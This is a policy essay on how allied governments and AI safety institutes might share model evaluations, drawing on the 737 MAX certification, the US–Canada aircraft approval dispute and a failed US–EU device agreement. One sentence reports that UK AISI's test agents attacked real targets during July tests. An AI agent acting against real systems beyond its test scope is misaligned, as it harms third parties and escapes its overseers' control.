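National verdicts work badly if a model can spread across borders after one lenient government passes it. Suppose State B passes the model in the opening example, and the developer, which is based there, publishes the weights online. Criminals anywhere can then download them, so the failing verdicts from States A and C protect nobody. A common threshold would prevent the country with the loosest rule from deciding for everyone.

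A shared passing threshold would stop a government from lowering its own to attract developers. If governments set the threshold before anyone sees the score, developers would know in advance what they had to achieve, and governments would find it harder to invent a reason to pass a favoured company.

The amount of risk a country accepts is a political choice, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it. A country with weak cyber defences may want a strict limit, while another may accept more risk because it expects large medical benefits. If ten governments had to agree on one limit, they might spend years negotiating and end up with whatever the least cautious member would accept.

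MDSAP partly supports this second position. Its members share auditors, a manual and a scale for grading faults, and South Korea can apply a stricter limit without asking the others to change theirs. But a country that distrusts a factory can keep its catheters out. A government can similarly forbid a developer to offer a closed model in its country, though an attacker abroad could still use the model against that country's networks. Once the weights are public, the government can no longer keep the model out this way.

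The case for a common threshold is therefore strongest when a release is irreversible and could do very great harm, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Allies could agree on a minimum for a few such dangers and let any member be stricter. For most other risks, it seems better for allies to share measurements and let each government decide what passes, because governments can start sooner and correct their own mistakes.

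Governments would still need to follow some common procedure in reaching their own verdicts. Before the test begins, each could publish its limit, the figure it will compare with that limit and its rule on retests. The shared report would give the score, the interval and the test conditions, so anyone could work out which governments should fail the model. If State B passed a model that its own rule should have failed, its allies would know at once.

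Even a common minimum standard would depend on the government that can stop a release. Japan and Canada could agree on a limit, but it would have little effect on most of the allies' leading models until the United States agreed to apply it.

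## Does shared testing survive a failure or a political dispute?

Governments that rely on each other's tests take two risks that better measurement cannot remove. A trusted partner may miss a deadly fault, or a government may threaten to cancel an approval as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Aviation authorities have faced both since 2018.

### How the 737 MAX passed

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737-8 MAX as a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. To make the aircraft handle as the rules required, Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. One MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights MCAS reacted to a false reading of the angle at which the wings met the air.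 The first two safety issues in a review by the FAA (2021) are that MCAS relied on a single sensor for this angle and that it could repeat the nose-down command.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA asked other authorities to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls. An independent chairman led a panel of 28 people from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU, Canada, China and Indonesia. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

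The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit of Boeing employees. The panel did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities use it. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

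Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during the project and made it much more aggressive. Some certification documents still described the earlier version, and the description of the software was scattered across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of it.

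Boeing's safety figures depended on a doubtful assumption. A failure as serious as this one was supposed to have a probability of at most one in ten million. The safety assessment multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

By this reasoning, the system itself could fail a thousand times more often than the limit seemed to allow. The panel noted that this was not standard practice, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights. In another test, Boeing showed that the aircraft was still controllable after the stabiliser had moved 0.6 degrees, at 0.2 degrees per second for three seconds. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees per second, which would have been 0.81 degrees over the same time. A foreign authority that saw only the results would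 have noticed neither problem.

Foreign authorities had little chance of being better informed than the FAA. EASA and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, had both reviewed how Boeing developed the aircraft. But a second authority concentrates on features that are new or unusual, and the panel thought nobody had clearly presented MCAS as one. Reviewers also overlooked the angle sensor because it was the same as on the previous 737. The review covered the parts that Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected, but not an old part on which a new one now depended. An AI institute could make the same mistake if a developer connected an approved model to a new payment tool and the institute tested only the tool.

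### What the other authorities did

After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA's partners did not wait for it.

| Date in March 2019 | Authorities that grounded the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the EU |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

Other countries' regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they had each kept the power to decide what flies in their own airspace, whatever they had agreed about certificates. They had much less control over what happened between the two crashes. An FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the public learned of it only a year later, from Congress. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that after a crash, other countries depend on the home authority to act in their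 interest, and that this authority applies its own view of acceptable risk. It recommended that the FAA share as much safety information as possible. It also suggested that after a fatal crash the FAA might tolerate only 10% to 25% of the risk it normally accepts while a manufacturer works on a fix.

American export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations restricted the panel's access to some information. Allies that investigated a failure of an American AI model together would probably run into export controls too, unless they had settled the question of access beforehand.

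EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again in Europe. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself instead of leaving this to the FAA, and complete its own broader review. Investigators had to understand both crashes well enough, and pilots had to have adequate training. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA cleared it on 18 November, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021, 70 days later. EASA's rules let pilots silence a distracting false stall warning, which the FAA's did not, and temporarily banned certain precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of data on the wing angle. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

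European regulators continued their closer scrutiny with later designs. In January 2021 Boeing announced changes to the flight-control electronics of its next large airliner, the 777X, after discussing with regulators what they would now require.

Recognition therefore narrowed but did not collapse. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy, and partners began to look harder at the riskiest parts of American designs. But the US–EU agreement stayed in force, and under the procedures that took effect in 2023, each authority still accepts most of the other's work. The authorities repaired the scheme mainly by using their existing right to examine a design more closely when they had a reason.

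### Approval as leverage

By 2026, the time Canada took to check American aircraft designs more carefully had become a trade grievance. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the 737 MAX but now wanted to go through American designs "like a fine-tooth comb". Retirements and staff transfers slowed the work further.

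Four business jets from the American company Gulfstream were waiting for Canadian approval. The FAA had certified the oldest, the G500, in 2018 and the newest, the G800, in 2025. Transport Canada worried that ice could form in their fuel systems. The FAA knew of the problem and had given Gulfstream a temporary exemption for the G700 and G800. According to the radio station 620 CKRM, the company had until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel systems worked properly in icy conditions. Canada hesitated to approve the jets without that proof.

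On 29 January 2026 President Trump announced that he was "hereby decertifying" the Global Express jets made by Bombardier, Gulfstream's Canadian competitor. About 150 of them were on the American register, according to Fortune (2026). He also threatened a 50% tariff on all Canadian aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, backed him and said he expected other authorities to accept American certifications. In Bloomberg's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026), Bedford also questioned whether those authorities devoted as many resources to American products as the FAA did to theirs. The question was reasonable because an authority with the right to review an aircraft already certified elsewhere can delay a foreign competitor simply by being short of staff. Even the US–EU procedures set no overall time limit for a technical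 review.

Transport Canada approved the G500 and G600 in mid-February, with extra conditions, according to AvBrief's *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*. It approved the G700 and G800 on 23 February, while the proof about ice was still outstanding, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026). The transport minister denied that political pressure played any part. Trump never carried out the threatened decertification, and experts had doubted that he could, since the FAA normally makes that decision.

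The timing suggests that the threat worked, but the extra conditions suggest that Canada's engineers had not simply given up. Nobody outside the department can be sure. That uncertainty is damaging because a third country that used to rely on Canadian approvals now has to wonder whether this one reflects an engineer's judgment or a minister's fear of tariffs.

Trump renewed the threat in September, after trade talks had collapsed. Canada had already granted the Gulfstream approvals he had demanded earlier. He now demanded that Bombardier build in the United States if it wanted to sell there, Reuters reported in *Trump says Canada’s Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there* (2026). Richardson (2026) recalls in *‘We’re going to take care of Bombardier’* that Trump also wrote that Bombardier's products "aren't good enough", although the FAA had approved them.

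Trump dropped his threats against Bombardier, the Canadian jet maker, on a visit to Kansas in October. Shepardson and Lampert (2026), in *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing US jobs*, report that the company employs 1,500 people in Wichita and that a Kansas senator facing a difficult election had lobbied the White House. Bombardier has about 3,500 American workers and buys from about 2,800 American suppliers, according to Reynolds (2026), in *A U.S. ban on Bombardier sales could ‘massively’ disrupt American aerospace*. US airlines also use Canadian-built aircraft on many regional routes. Bombardier kept its market because a ban would have hurt Americans too, and the safety of its aircraft had little to do with the decision.

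### An agreement that never worked

Mutual recognition can also fail before any accident or political dispute. In May 1998 the United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six product areas. Its annex on medical devices would have let European testing bodies check certain devices, and the factories that made them, against American rules, and let American bodies do the same for European rules. The two sides planned a three-year transition, with joint training and sample reports, to build confidence in each other's testers, but the annex never became fully operational.

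The FDA was still responsible for the safety of devices in the United States, but under the annex it was to rely on private firms chosen by European governments. It wanted evidence that each firm could apply American rules, and it did not get enough during the transition. Manufacturers had little reason to volunteer for trial reviews, since they could still apply to the FDA directly. Signing a treaty could not make the FDA trust these firms, and neither side lost much by continuing as before.

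The same agreement had an annex on inspections of medicine factories, which stalled for similar reasons but later recovered. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. American and European officials then spent several years observing and assessing each other's inspectorates, and agreed on a revised annex in 2017. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 EU states, one at a time. Public inspectorates are probably easier for a government to trust than private firms. Both sides also stood to gain, because they had been inspecting many of the same factories and could now send inspectors elsewhere.

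This suggests that the AI institutes should be wary of announcing recognition too early. An agreement would be more likely to succeed if it began with a fixed number of trial evaluations, funding for them and a date for deciding whether they had been good enough. It could then add partners and types of test one at a time.

### Five safeguards

Five features helped aviation's scheme to survive, and the AI institutes have only parts of them.

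| Safeguard | Aviation authorities | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Right to look again | Can examine worrying features and refuse approval | The EU can demand access; most others need the developer's consent |
| Notice of incidents | Must report unsafe conditions to partners | Voluntary |
| Suspension clause | Can stop accepting disputed findings | No binding recognition to suspend |
| Independent capacity | Several have their own engineers and test pilots | Strong in Britain, uneven elsewhere |
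| Mutual dependence | Strong between the large aircraft makers | Lopsided, because most leading developers are American |

The right to recheck a partner's evaluations is most useful when institutes choose carefully which ones to repeat. Suppose an institute accepts 20 evaluations from a partner, two of which have missed something serious. If it repeats four at random and has a 50% chance of spotting the error in each faulty one it repeats, it has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. It would do much better to repeat evaluations that cover the most dangerous abilities or depend on a new method. Random checks are useful for judging a partner's general standard over several years, but they would probably not have caught the flaws in MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

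Partners have to report failures to each other quickly as well as honestly. UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 that its agents had attacked real targets during tests in July. If another institute had been using the same set-up in the meantime, it could have had the same accident. An agreement could require a short private warning within a day or two and a full account later. It should also cover mistakes in evaluations, such as a scoring error in a report that partners have already used.

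A suspension clause lets a dissatisfied government stop accepting some results without leaving the agreement. Under the US–EU aviation agreement, if consultation fails, either side can suspend its acceptance of the disputed findings. Approvals from before the suspension remain valid. An AI institute that lost confidence in a partner's cyber tests could stop accepting them while still accepting the partner's work on biology. It would give its reasons in writing and say what evidence would change its mind, perhaps a repeat of the test with its own staff present. Such a clause would not have helped Britain when it lost access to American models in September 2026, because the United States had never promised that access.

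A government needs its own testing capacity to make use of the other rights. EASA could insist on its own review of the MAX because it had the staff to carry one out. Canada and Kenya, which have no record of running a model in the Network's joint exercises, could suspend recognition of a partner's tests but might have none of their own to replace them.

Political independence also helps. Trump could announce that he was decertifying an aircraft, but the FAA, a separate agency with its own legal duties, would have had to do it. That protection is incomplete, since the head of the FAA publicly supported the president's complaint. CAISI has less protection, because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders and American access to models depends largely on voluntary agreements.

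### Does aviation have more to lose?

A sceptic could reply that aviation is a poor guide to how long an AI scheme would last. If the United States and Europe stopped accepting each other's certificates, manufacturers would lose billions, airlines would be short of aircraft, and voters would notice, but most people would never hear about two AI institutes ending their sharing of results. Crashes also force authorities to fix their mistakes, whereas a poor AI evaluation may go undetected for years, or the resulting harm may be hard to trace to it.

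This is largely right about the present. No government yet has to accept another's AI evaluation before a product can go on sale, so few companies would fight to save the arrangement the way Bombardier's Kansas workers and their senator did. Allies have some leverage, because American developers want customers in allied countries, South Korean factories make much of the memory in AI chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a government that threatened to cut off those machines over access to one model would start a much bigger dispute than the original one.

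If the institutes specialised, they would be more useful to each other, and a country that left would lose tests it could not easily replace. But a partner that depends entirely on another's tests cannot check them, which is how foreign regulators came to know so little about MCAS. Having at least two institutes able to run each important type of test would preserve some of the incentive to stay and some of the ability to check results. With ten members and five types of test, each member would need to be competent in only one type.
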